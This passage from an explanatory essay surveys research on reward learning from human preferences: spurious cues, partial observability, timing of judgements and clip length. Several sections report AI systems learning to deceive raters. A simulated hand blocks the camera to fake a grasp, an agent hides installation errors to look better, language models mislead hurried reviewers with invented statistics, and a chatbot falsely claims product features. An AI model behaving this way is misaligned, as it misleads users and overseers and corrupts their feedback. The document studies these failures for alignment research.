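In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner gets most of its reward from forward speed. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was wrongly higher for a slow policy (1,608) than for a much faster one trained on the true reward (1,101). With 7,140 pairs, the slow and fast policies scored about equally, at 684 and 676. With 52,326 pairs, the faster policy scored much higher, at 816 to the slow policy's 191.

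More data had therefore largely corrected the reward model. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on one feature that the model can observe directly. The policy trained on the reward model still did poorly, with a true reward of 1,237 against 3,447. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, since the agent would have received a higher learned reward for running faster, and they expect more careful training to fix it.

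The other tasks improved less. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding but only from 0.040 to 0.100 in Reacher. The pair counts overstate how much new information the reward model received, because the number of pairs grew 67-fold while the number of trajectories grew only about eightfold, from 40 to 324. Comparing the same trajectories in more combinations doesn't add new behaviours, such as moving the spoon behind the head.

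### Later experiments

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. The researchers simulated a robot arm with two cubes on a table and used a program to label trajectories as preferred when the arm handled the larger cube. In each training task, the larger cube was always the same colour. They then swapped the colours and tested the reward model again.

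With camera images as input, the ordinary Bradley–Terry method's accuracy fell from 0.833 to 0.167 on a picking task and from 1.000 to 0.053 on a pulling task. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these models were mostly relying on colour. A version given measurements of the scene instead of images did better. Its accuracy fell to 0.540 on picking, but only from 1.000 to 0.987 on a pushing task. A perfect correlation in the pool therefore lets the model use the cue but doesn't force it to, because the feature it learns also depends on the input and the network.

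In the same experiment, a broader pool made an image-based model follow colour less consistently. The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the other two. When a single model learned all four tasks together, its accuracy after the colour swap rose from 0.167 to 0.533 on picking and from 0.053 to 0.587 on pulling, which is still close to guessing. Using 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 200 improved the ordinary methods only slightly.

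Hwang and colleagues also gave the model a reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and trained it to explain the preference by that reason. This raised accuracy after the swap to at least 0.96 on all four image-based tasks, because the reasons supplied information that the pairs lacked. But the researchers had a program write correct reasons, and point out that people's reasons may be noisy or costly to obtain.

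McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, varied the pool of clips by changing how long a HalfCheetah agent trained between rounds of comparisons. The number of comparisons stayed the same, and a program generated the labels. With more training between rounds, the agent improved and more of its clips showed fast running.

McKinney and colleagues then froze each learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did worse the better the original agent had been. They suggest that the reward model had been trained on too little of the transition from bad to good running to guide an untrained agent. A pool full of good behaviour can therefore be a poor basis for a reward function, although they did not see this effect in their simpler grid tasks.

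In one of those grid tasks, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The pool contained few visits to the other room, and some reward models wrongly gave high scores to states there. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors and prevented the failures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested their repaired reward functions by training new policies with them. Most did nearly as well as possible, but one for controlling blood glucose got worse when trained for much longer than during the repair.

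### When the cue and the cause come apart only sometimes

Cues rarely match causes perfectly outside deliberately extreme experiments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) apply causal inference to this case in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. Reliable learning is possible if every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition they call latent positivity. When features are strongly correlated, some combinations are so rare that learning requires a lot of data.

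In the two-feature example, suppose $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$ have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, and that most comparisons are close. The variance of the estimate of $a-b$ is then $(1+0.9)/(1-0.9) = 19$ times that of $a+b$, so it takes 19 times as many comparisons to estimate the difference between the weights as precisely as their sum.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect using written responses scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. A program generated the preferences, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. As the correlation between the scores in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on similar data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on data where the correlation was negative. Both scores determined the preferences, so the model's error was in how it weighed two causes.

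Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, go further and argue that even unlimited data usually leave some weight on the cue. They study a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, and assume that its scores are weighted sums of fixed features and that differences between scores are small. Write $m_x$ and $m_z$ for how much the preferred behaviour exceeds the rejected one on each feature, on average, and $\rho$ for the correlation. With one cause and one cue of equal spread, their equations reduce, up to a common factor, to

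$$a + \rho\,b = m_x, \qquad \rho\,a + b = m_z$$

so that

$$b = \frac{m_z - \rho\,m_x}{1-\rho^2}$$

The cue gets no weight only if $m_z$ is exactly $\rho\,m_x$, which is 0.45 when $\rho = 0.9$ and $m_x = 0.50$. If $m_z$ is 0.48 instead, the cue's weight $b$ is about 0.16 and the cause's weight $a$ is about 0.36. The excess of 0.03 gives the cue almost half the weight of the cause because it is divided by $1-\rho^2$, which is only 0.19.

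This can happen even if every label is correct. For example, the tap may be either on or off while the number of clean plates varies, so the cue doesn't rise in proportion to the cause. But if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and depend only on the cause, $m_z$ equals $\rho\,m_x$ under these assumptions, and the cue's weight goes to zero. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues implies the same when the pairs differ in every direction. Unlimited data can therefore remove an imperfect cue if people's errors follow that formula.

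More training data did not help in experiments with a neural network. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the work, reports that the network's accuracy with the correlations reversed stayed at about 25 percent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues then added ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in their cues, with the winner chosen at random. In the two-feature example, a tie has $\Delta x = 0$, so it tests $b$ alone, and random labels push $b$ towards zero. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70 percent with 32,000 pairs. The choice of ties also mattered, because the model learns nothing from ties it already scores equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found that 500 ties on which the existing model's scores differed most worked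 better than 1,500 random ones.

It is hard to identify behaviours that are equally good, because someone who already judges quality by the cue will choose pairs that aren't equal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to separate causes from cues inside the reward model, so that changing only a cue doesn't change the model's output.

### Implications for clip length

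The robots in Tien and colleagues' study learned superficial cues from whole trajectories, so the fault can occur without short clips. This is strong evidence against any account that blames clip length alone. Replacing partial return with regret would not have added the missing spoon movements to the pool either.

Tien and colleagues did not compare clips of different lengths, so their results don't show that clip length is unimportant. Having one label for so many steps may also have made the superficial cues harder to rule out. Clip length also affects which differences a pair contains, as with the clips that stopped before the gripper closed on the cup. The two views are therefore compatible.

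The experiments also provide little evidence about how common the fault is. Tien and colleagues chose tasks that exhibit it. Hwang and colleagues built tasks to produce it, as did Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) with the Confusing Minigrid benchmark in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. The robot tasks are simulations, and Tien and colleagues' tasks describe each state with a short list of hand-built features. A real camera image contains many more possible cues, but in a varied real environment more of them may also vary independently of the cause.

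None of these robot experiments used human raters. A person might notice that a spinning arm looks wrong and say so, which the labelling program could not do. But a person might also mislabel a comparison by preferring a spoon that only looks close to the mouth from the camera's angle.

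## The view that raters judge by what is easy to see

People have to judge from a video, a log file or a page of text, and they can only label what that format lets them notice, whereas a program can label by the true reward. On this view, the superficial cue is in the labels before the reward function is fitted to them.

In the dishwashing example, a rater who likes the sight of running water may choose the clip with more water even when it has fewer clean plates. That label is wrong, and a reward model that learns to reward water has accurately learned the preference the rater expressed. In the fault described in the previous section, by contrast, every label may be correct and the error comes from the model's inference.

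The two faults need different remedies, because a better pool of clips can't correct raters who reward the cue themselves. Suppose raters' choices follow $\alpha x + \beta z$, where $x$ is the number of plates, $z$ is litres of water and $\beta$ is the weight that raters wrongly give to water. Pairs in which plates and water vary separately make it possible to estimate both weights. If $\beta$ is 0, such pairs remove the cue from the learned reward. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the learned reward still counts a litre of water as half a plate, and the pairs only make that estimate more precise.

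### The hand in front of the camera

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's 2017 post about its work with DeepMind. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to block the camera's view of an object with its hand. Flat video gives few clues to depth, so on screen this looked like a grasp.

Here the raters themselves rewarded the cue, so more varied pairs would not have helped as long as they mistook the appearance of a grasp for a real one. A longer clip would have helped only if it went on to show the hand failing to lift the object. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and reports that this addressed the problem. It gives no figures for how many labels were wrong or how much the lines helped, so the case shows that raters can make this mistake but not how often they do.

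Training can also multiply such mistakes, because raters keep judging clips of the agent's latest behaviour. A trick that fools them earns more reward, so the agent uses it more, and raters then see more clips they are likely to mislabel.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Their rater compares whole trajectories but sees only an observation $o$ of each one, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which trajectory $s$ took place, and values the observation at the average true return under that belief, where the return $G(s)$ is the trajectory's total reward:

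$$\bar G(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these averages in place of the true returns. An ordinary fitting procedure assumes that the rater saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns how good each trajectory looks to the rater rather than its true return.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics cards. The agent can install CUDA normally, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure.

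Suppose a failure is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −10 if the agent hides it, and skipping is worth 0. A rater who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden failure values a silent log at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. This is higher than the −5 for a visible error, so the reward model learns to favour hiding errors. A rater who puts the chance at 80 percent values the silent log at −8, which is lower than −5, so hiding errors no longer gives the agent an advantage.

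Their main theorem compares the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that is truly best, assuming that each trajectory always produces the same observation and that neither policy is best by the other's standard. Write $J$ for a policy's average true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent return. The difference between them is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the policy's trajectories, $E^+$, minus the average amount by which the rater underestimates them, $E^-$:

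$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ must be larger. The rater must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation deceptive inflation, and hiding the error messages is an example. They call reduced underestimation overjustification, because the agent gives up too much true performance to look good. For example, an agent may print a long log that the rater doesn't want to read, because a sceptical rater would otherwise assume that it had done nothing.

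Neither short clips nor a narrow pool can explain these failures, because the rater compares whole trajectories and the theorem allows unlimited comparisons. The theorem assumes that raters choose rationally given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

A fitting procedure that includes a model of the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for them. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small experiments with a simulated rater. The ordinary method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had used the command that hides errors. The comparisons therefore revealed only the average value of the two cases, leaving the value of each undetermined. In practice, someone would also have to find out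 each rater's beliefs, which differ from person to person.

### Videos with little motion

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) train a program that generates short videos from text descriptions. They train it directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The usual method makes two videos from the same description but starts each from its own random noise, so they often differ in how much they move. They report that raters tend to choose the stiller clip, because current generators make clean slow-motion videos but often produce distorted limbs or flickering when there is a lot of movement.

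The researchers generated pairs of five-second videos for 30,000 descriptions. Two people labelled each pair and a reviewer corrected errors, which left about 10,000 pairs with a clear winner. Training on these pairs improved the videos in most respects but reduced their motion. On MotionBench, a test set of 419 descriptions of human action, the motion score fell from 83.69 to 72.55.

The evidence that raters favoured stillness is mostly indirect. Part of it is the fall in motion. Wu and colleagues also tested two existing reward models on 10,000 videos, each paired with a frozen copy that repeated a single frame. VisionReward scored the frozen copy higher 68 to 71 percent of the time, compared with 18 to 20 percent for VideoReward. Both models score several qualities separately, but VisionReward weights them to match people's overall choices, while VideoReward averages them. This suggests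 that people's overall choices favour less motion.

That doesn't settle which fault occurred. The raters' instructions covered how well a video matched its description, its visual quality and its consistency over time, but not its amount of motion. A rater who chose a clean, nearly still clip over a distorted moving one may have followed these instructions correctly, and the generator may then have learned that moving less is an easy way to avoid distortions. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to raters' bias, but correct labels could have produced the same result. Having raters compare equally clean videos with different amounts of motion would separate the two explanations, because only a biased rater would keep choosing the stiller one.

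Their remedy works in either case. They mix a real video with noise until the mixture is 65 to 80 percent noise, then have the generator clean it up. Doing this twice with different noise gives two videos with nearly the same movement but different details. In the notation of the two-feature example, $\Delta z$ is close to 0 for every pair, so motion can hardly affect the choice. The pairs stop the training from removing the motion the generator already produced, but they don't teach it that motion is good.

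Matching the videos also lets people compare them second by second. In more than 60 percent of matched pairs, each video was better in some seconds and worse in others. A single label for such a pair rewards the winner's distortions along with its good parts. Wu and colleagues therefore had people label one-second segments in 10,000 of the pairs, which took about as long as labelling 30,000 whole pairs.

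| Training data | Motion, VideoJAM-bench | Motion, MotionBench | Visual quality | Match to description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 84.16 | 83.69 | 0.192 | 0.770 |
| Independent pairs | 80.25 | 72.55 | 0.371 | 0.867 |
| Matched pairs | 84.69 | 79.95 | 0.341 | 0.843 |
| Matched pairs, one-second labels | 85.38 | 84.73 | 0.376 | 0.863 |

The last two columns are for VideoJAM-bench, a set of 128 descriptions with difficult motion. Matching alone preserved most of the motion but lost some quality, which the one-second labels recovered.

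A further test suggests that the improvement came from training the generator on which seconds were better, not from people judging short segments more accurately. Wu and colleagues combined the one-second labels into one label per video by majority vote. Training on these gave almost the same results as training on people's labels for whole videos, with a visual quality of 0.342 against 0.341. With 5,000 labelled videos, half-second labels did about as well as one-second labels but cost twice as much, and two-second labels did slightly worse.

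A machine rater was much more sensitive to the format. Labels from OpenAI's o3 model matched people's on only 53.45 percent of five-second videos when it judged each video whole, but on 70.59 percent when it judged one-second pieces and took a majority vote.

The project's generator also seems to have learned a superficial cue from correct labels. In some early pairs, one video stayed closer to the real footage, and people usually preferred it, often because it had fewer distortions. The generator soon fitted these preferences very well, but its videos did not improve. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to recognise statistical traces of how each video was made. They fixed this by using the same proportion of noise for both videos in a pair.

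### Persuasive answers and limited time

Raters can also miss things because they run out of time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could spot a language model's wrong answers before and after it had trained on a learned or simulated human reward. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its answer. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to test it.

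Wen and colleagues trained two question-answering models, one on a reward model built for the task and the other on a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences. Approval of their answers rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points respectively, and approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness hardly changed. People also accepted wrong answers more often:

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
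|---|---|---|
| Question answering, built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not simply making less effort. The trained model supported its wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations, and its arguments contradicted themselves less. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the rater wrote.

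However, the time limits applied only to the people who judged the results. The people who labelled data for the task-specific reward model had no time limit, and a program set the programming reward by checking whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's results had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, close to the 0.63 between two people's judgements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to mislead hurried raters, but it doesn't show that a model learns this from labels made in a hurry.

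Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that errors in the setup caused much of the effect. They examined the code and describe two serious problems with the question-answering task in their full post on ICLR Blogposts. The reward models never saw the passage that the question was about. The answering model saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to find the right answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

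They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the choice of model or prompt. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

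This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it fits the more general argument about format. A reward model without access to the passage can score an argument only by how it sounds, much as Lang and colleagues' rater can judge an installation only by its log. The criticism also means that the fault the experiment illustrates is the reward model's missing information, not the raters' judgement. The people who judged the arguments in the task-specific data had further information to check them against. Even if they labelled every argument correctly, a reward model without that information could learn only what correct arguments tend to sound like.

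### Judging after the outcome

Raters can't judge some behaviour well at the time, however long they look at it. A shopper may be happy with a chatbot's advice on buying a television until it arrives and disappoints them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore show raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helps a customer choose between three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that one has it, a customer who rates the conversation straight away will probably be pleased and give a good rating. If the customer finds out what the television can do before rating, the chatbot doesn't get a good rating for the same lie.

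The simulated outcome doesn't need to be perfectly accurate, as long as it doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims. Immediate raters have to predict the outcome, and the chatbot can make their predictions more optimistic by exaggerating, but exaggeration doesn't change the simulated television. In terms of the regret model, a rater who sees the simulated outcome no longer has to guess the value of the state in which the conversation ends.

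Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, provided all the training labels by playing the customer and choosing between two services. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice, then tested two versions of the chatbot with 200 people. Each person talked to one version, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and participants gave a second rating. The true benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest price.

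| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret about the decision | 64% | 23% |

In this table, "regret" has its everyday meaning and is based on whether buyers wanted to return the product. People first rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one served them far worse. Comparisons made at that point would have done almost nothing to train a reward model to score the better chatbot higher. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement can determine which cue the labels reflect.

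The remedy is less certain to work as well with human labels, because the training labels came from a language model. The shopping task also has an outcome that is easy to simulate and check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. Raters who see only one simulated outcome can also reward luck, as with the winning lottery ticket. They need to see enough outcomes for good and bad luck to balance.

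### Changing how raters judge

If the format influences the labels, a better format might improve them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes experiments on this in a version of the delivery game that Knox and colleagues used to compare partial return with regret. The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one formula or the other.

The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret next to it. Between 39 and 43 people took part in each condition, and their choices clearly shifted to follow whichever number they saw. Displaying these numbers requires knowing the true reward, so researchers can't do it when the reward is what they are trying to learn.

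The researchers then trained groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves. The training also worked well in the same game. In a new game with a spaceship, people trained on partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but those trained on regret showed no such improvement. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired them out, but untrained people's choices were already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

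The easiest method was to change the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. The shifts were small, and only the one towards partial return was statistically significant. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly moved people towards another.

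People trained to use the partial return formula followed it well, but reward functions learned from their answers under that formula led to good driving less often than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial return can reveal. A rater can therefore be consistent and follow instructions exactly without providing the information that the reward model needs.

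These experiments show that displays, training and wording can change labels. They don't show that such changes remove superficial cues, because participants knew the true rewards and could clearly see everything that mattered in the game. OpenAI's white lines addressed a different problem by giving raters a better view of the scene without telling them how to judge it.

### Whether rater errors average out

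A common reply is that people's errors are mostly noise. The 2017 procedure reflects this idea by allowing for random answers. If mistakes are equally likely to favour either clip, enough labels will reveal what raters prefer overall. Random errors still do harm, but some training methods tolerate a fair number of them. When Wu and colleagues reversed 20 percent of their one-second labels at random, visual quality fell only from 0.376 to 0.368, though it fell to 0.250 when they reversed 40 percent.

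Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, dispute the assumption that errors favour neither side. They argue that raters' judgements may depend on their state while they work, such as stress or fatigue. If $r(A \mid s)$ is the score that a rater in state $s$ would give response A, the labels reflect an average over all the states in which people worked:

$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\text{logistic}\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)\right]$$

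Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but A is more soothing. If stress makes half the raters score A higher by 0.4 and the other half score it lower by 0.4, the first half choose A about 60 percent of the time and the second half about 40 percent, which averages to the correct 50 percent. But if shared working conditions make every rater score A higher by 0.4, A wins about 60 percent of the time. Increasing the number of independent labels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the typical sampling error from about 5 percentage points to about half a point, but it doesn't correct this bias, so the reward model learns the wrong preference more precisely.

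Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it but no data showing that it happens. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain among such workers concerns people who screen harmful content, not people who compare responses.

Wen and colleagues' study better supports the general point about shared errors. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model's training than before. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters accepted 65.1 percent of its wrong answers. If each rater independently accepted each wrong answer with that probability, a majority of five raters would accept about 77 percent of them, so voting would make the labels worse.

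Checking whether raters agree with each other would not expose this kind of error, because everyone who watched the simulated hand from the same camera angle had the same reason to think it was holding the object.

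## Whether longer segments give better reward functions

The simplest reason to expect longer segments to help is that they can show whether a behaviour succeeded. If a clip runs long enough to show a simulated hand failing to lift an object, the rater doesn't have to guess from the camera angle whether the hand is holding it. But the rater still gives only one answer per pair, and a longer clip contains more steps that could explain that answer.

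Several groups have compared clips of different lengths. Christiano and colleagues and Knox and colleagues did so in side experiments, and *SP3O* adds a mathematical analysis of the best length. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested clip length on a simulated runner that has to satisfy two raters with conflicting wishes, and *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) tested it on simulated robot arms. A program supplied the labels in all five experiments, although Christiano and colleagues also describe how clip length affected their human raters.

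| | Clip lengths, in steps | Kept equal | Effect of longer clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 1 v 15–60 | Number of comparisons | Much better |
| Knox and colleagues | 1 to 20 | Number of comparisons | Better or little changed, depending on the labelling rule |
| Adikari and colleagues | 1, 35 and 50 | Number of comparisons | Slower start, better finish |
| *SP3O* | 5 to 40 | Steps viewed | Better only with a larger budget |
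| Taranovic and colleagues | 1 upwards, including 32 and 64 | Steps viewed, roughly | Worse if the agent learns from single steps |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether researchers kept the number of comparisons or the total number of steps equal. When the number of comparisons is equal, 50-step clips show fifty times as much behaviour as one-step clips, which gives longer clips a built-in advantage. That advantage disappears if the total number of steps is equal, and longer clips then have to make up for providing fewer comparisons.

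### What human raters gain from a longer clip

On the simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced clips with single frames and kept the number of labels at 700. Performance differed greatly, and they estimate that getting the same results from single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. They could not run this test on the Atari games because the reward model there needed several consecutive frames as input.

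Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds because of how viewing time varied with clip length. With very short clips, raters needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening a clip further saved hardly any time. With longer clips, viewing time grew roughly in line with length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which it still grew this way. Comparing these clips took people nearly as little time as comparing single states, and each answer was much more useful.

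At the other extreme, earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues, who used short clips, needed about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. Their tasks were also much harder, so these differences can't be attributed to segment length alone. Still, the number of comparisons can be a misleading measure of the human time they take.

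Results from the Atari game Qbert suggest that clips can also be too short for people to judge. The player hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to judge. With program-generated labels on clips of the same length, the agent eventually played about as well as one trained on the true reward. The clips therefore contained enough information for a program that could read the rewards, though perhaps not for a person. This evidence is weak because there was only one run with human labels and longer clips weren't tested.

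A longer clip also gives raters more to weigh up. In Reacher, where an arm has to bring its fingertip to a target, raters were told to prefer an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance over one that was near the target for a while and then far away. Without such a rule, two raters could weigh the same moments differently.

### When program-generated labels improved with length

Knox and colleagues tested clip lengths from 1 to 20 steps in 30 random grid worlds, using between 3 and 3,000 comparisons. A program chose each clip's starting position and actions at random, then labelled the pairs either by partial return, the sum of rewards inside the clip, or by regret, which also accounts for what the clip's decisions will lead to. The team always fitted the reward function with the formula that had produced the labels.

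They counted the worlds in which each learned reward led to near-optimal behaviour, then ranked the clip lengths by this count. Kendall's τ measures how well that ranking agrees with the order from shortest to longest. It is 1 if longer clips always did better and averages 0 if length made no difference.

| Labelling rule | τ, labels without errors | τ, labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
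| Regret | 0.25 (not significant) | 0.47 |

Since τ depends only on the order, it doesn't measure the size of the improvement, which Knox and colleagues judged from their plots. It was large for error-free labels based on partial return, smaller but still visible when those labels contained errors, and minor for regret labels with errors. With error-free labels, regret clearly beat partial return on the shortest clips, but the two did about equally well at 20 steps.

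This pattern makes sense if longer clips help by including more of the consequences of the actions shown. Partial return leaves out everything after the last step, so a longer clip adds information, as the two-step clips did in the detour example. Regret already accounts for those consequences, so a longer clip adds less.

Longer clips may also have helped partial return because they are more likely to run past the end of an episode, which partly solves the added-constant problem.

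A researcher can't tell from either explanation how to use a rater's time. With 3,000 comparisons, the one-step clips contained 6,000 steps in total and the 20-step clips contained 120,000, so a person would need far longer to watch the 20-step clips.

The same problem affects the experiment by Adikari and colleagues. They used two scripted teachers for a runner, one that preferred fast running and one that preferred a slow, energy-efficient gait, and trained a separate reward model on each teacher's preferences. With 300 comparisons per teacher, the agent learned faster at first with clips of 1 or 35 steps than with 50-step clips, but its progress with the shorter clips levelled off by about 200,000 training steps. Performance with 50-step clips then overtook the others and kept improving. The results are averaged over five runs.

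Adikari and colleagues suggest that the longer clips gave the reward model more context. Context can't have improved the labels, because a scripted teacher only adds up rewards, which works as well for one step as for fifty. The larger amount of behaviour in each comparison could explain the result on its own.

They also tried choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about, but this brought only a modest gain. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each comparison matters more than which clips it contains. This conclusion doesn't account for the rater's time, which would also rise with clip length.

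In a separate trial, two of the researchers each labelled 200 pairs of 50-step clips in under half an hour, or less than nine seconds per pair. People who know the task can therefore label clips of this length quickly, but the trial did not include other lengths.

### The best length for a fixed viewing budget

*SP3O* examines what happens when the number of steps a rater can watch is fixed. Its method trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments. If 40 of 50 answers favour clip A over clip B, the estimated probability that a rater prefers A is 0.8. The inverse logistic function converts this to a difference in value of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, about 1.39. Training then makes the actions in clip A more likely and those in clip B less likely, in proportion to that difference.

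The method assumes that raters add up the rewards in a clip and then add a guess about the rewards the agent on screen would go on to receive. In a task with a goal, for example, a rater would prefer an agent approaching the goal to one moving away from it, even if both are equally far from it on average. Regret instead depends on the rewards the best possible agent would go on to receive.

Suppose the rater's guess can be wrong by up to $\nu$ in either direction, and that raters can watch $N$ steps before each policy update. With clips of $L$ steps, they can make $n = N/(2L)$ comparisons. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total discounted reward from a clip and everything that follows it is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

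The first source of error is that the average over a limited sample of clips differs from the true average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits this error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no larger than

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

The second source is the rater's guess. It covers only the rewards from the end of the clip onwards, so discounting reduces the error to at most $\gamma^{L-1}\nu$. Together, these give

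$$\text{error} \le \gamma^{L-1}\nu + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

Longer clips reduce the error from raters' guesses but increase the sampling error, because there are fewer of them. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\nu = 5$, a policy's value can range from 0 to 100, and raters' guesses can be wrong by up to 5 points.

| Clip length | Sampling error, N = 1,000,000 | Error from raters' guesses | Total, N = 1,000,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
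|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 5.61 |
| 50 | 1.36 | 3.06 | 4.41 | 7.35 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 3.39 | 9.27 |
| 400 | 3.84 | 0.09 | 3.93 | 12.24 |

With a million steps, the bound is lowest at a length of about 200. With 100,000 steps, sampling error grows so quickly with length that the bound is lowest at a single step. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so the length that minimizes the bound may not minimize the actual error.

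If raters' guesses were perfect, $\nu$ would be 0 and one-step clips would always have the lowest bound. This fits the finding that regret labels gained little from longer clips, because the program that produced them knew exactly what each action would lead to. People don't know this, so there is more reason to use longer clips when people do the rating.

To test the trade-off, the researchers trained the simulated runner HalfCheetah on episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried eight clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets from one sixteenth to twice their usual budget, and averaged the results over 4,000 runs. The best clip length rose steadily with the budget, as the bound predicts.

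However, the simulated rater had unusually good information. It estimated what would follow a segment from the rewards the agent actually collected in the rest of the trajectory, so it never had to predict from the last frame whether a robot was about to fall.

The budgets also required far more judgements than people could provide. The usual budget equals 45 pairs of complete 1,000-step trajectories, or 90,000 steps, for each of 100 policy updates. In 20-step clips, that is 2,250 pairs per update. The program judged each pair 50 times, for a total of more than 11 million judgements.

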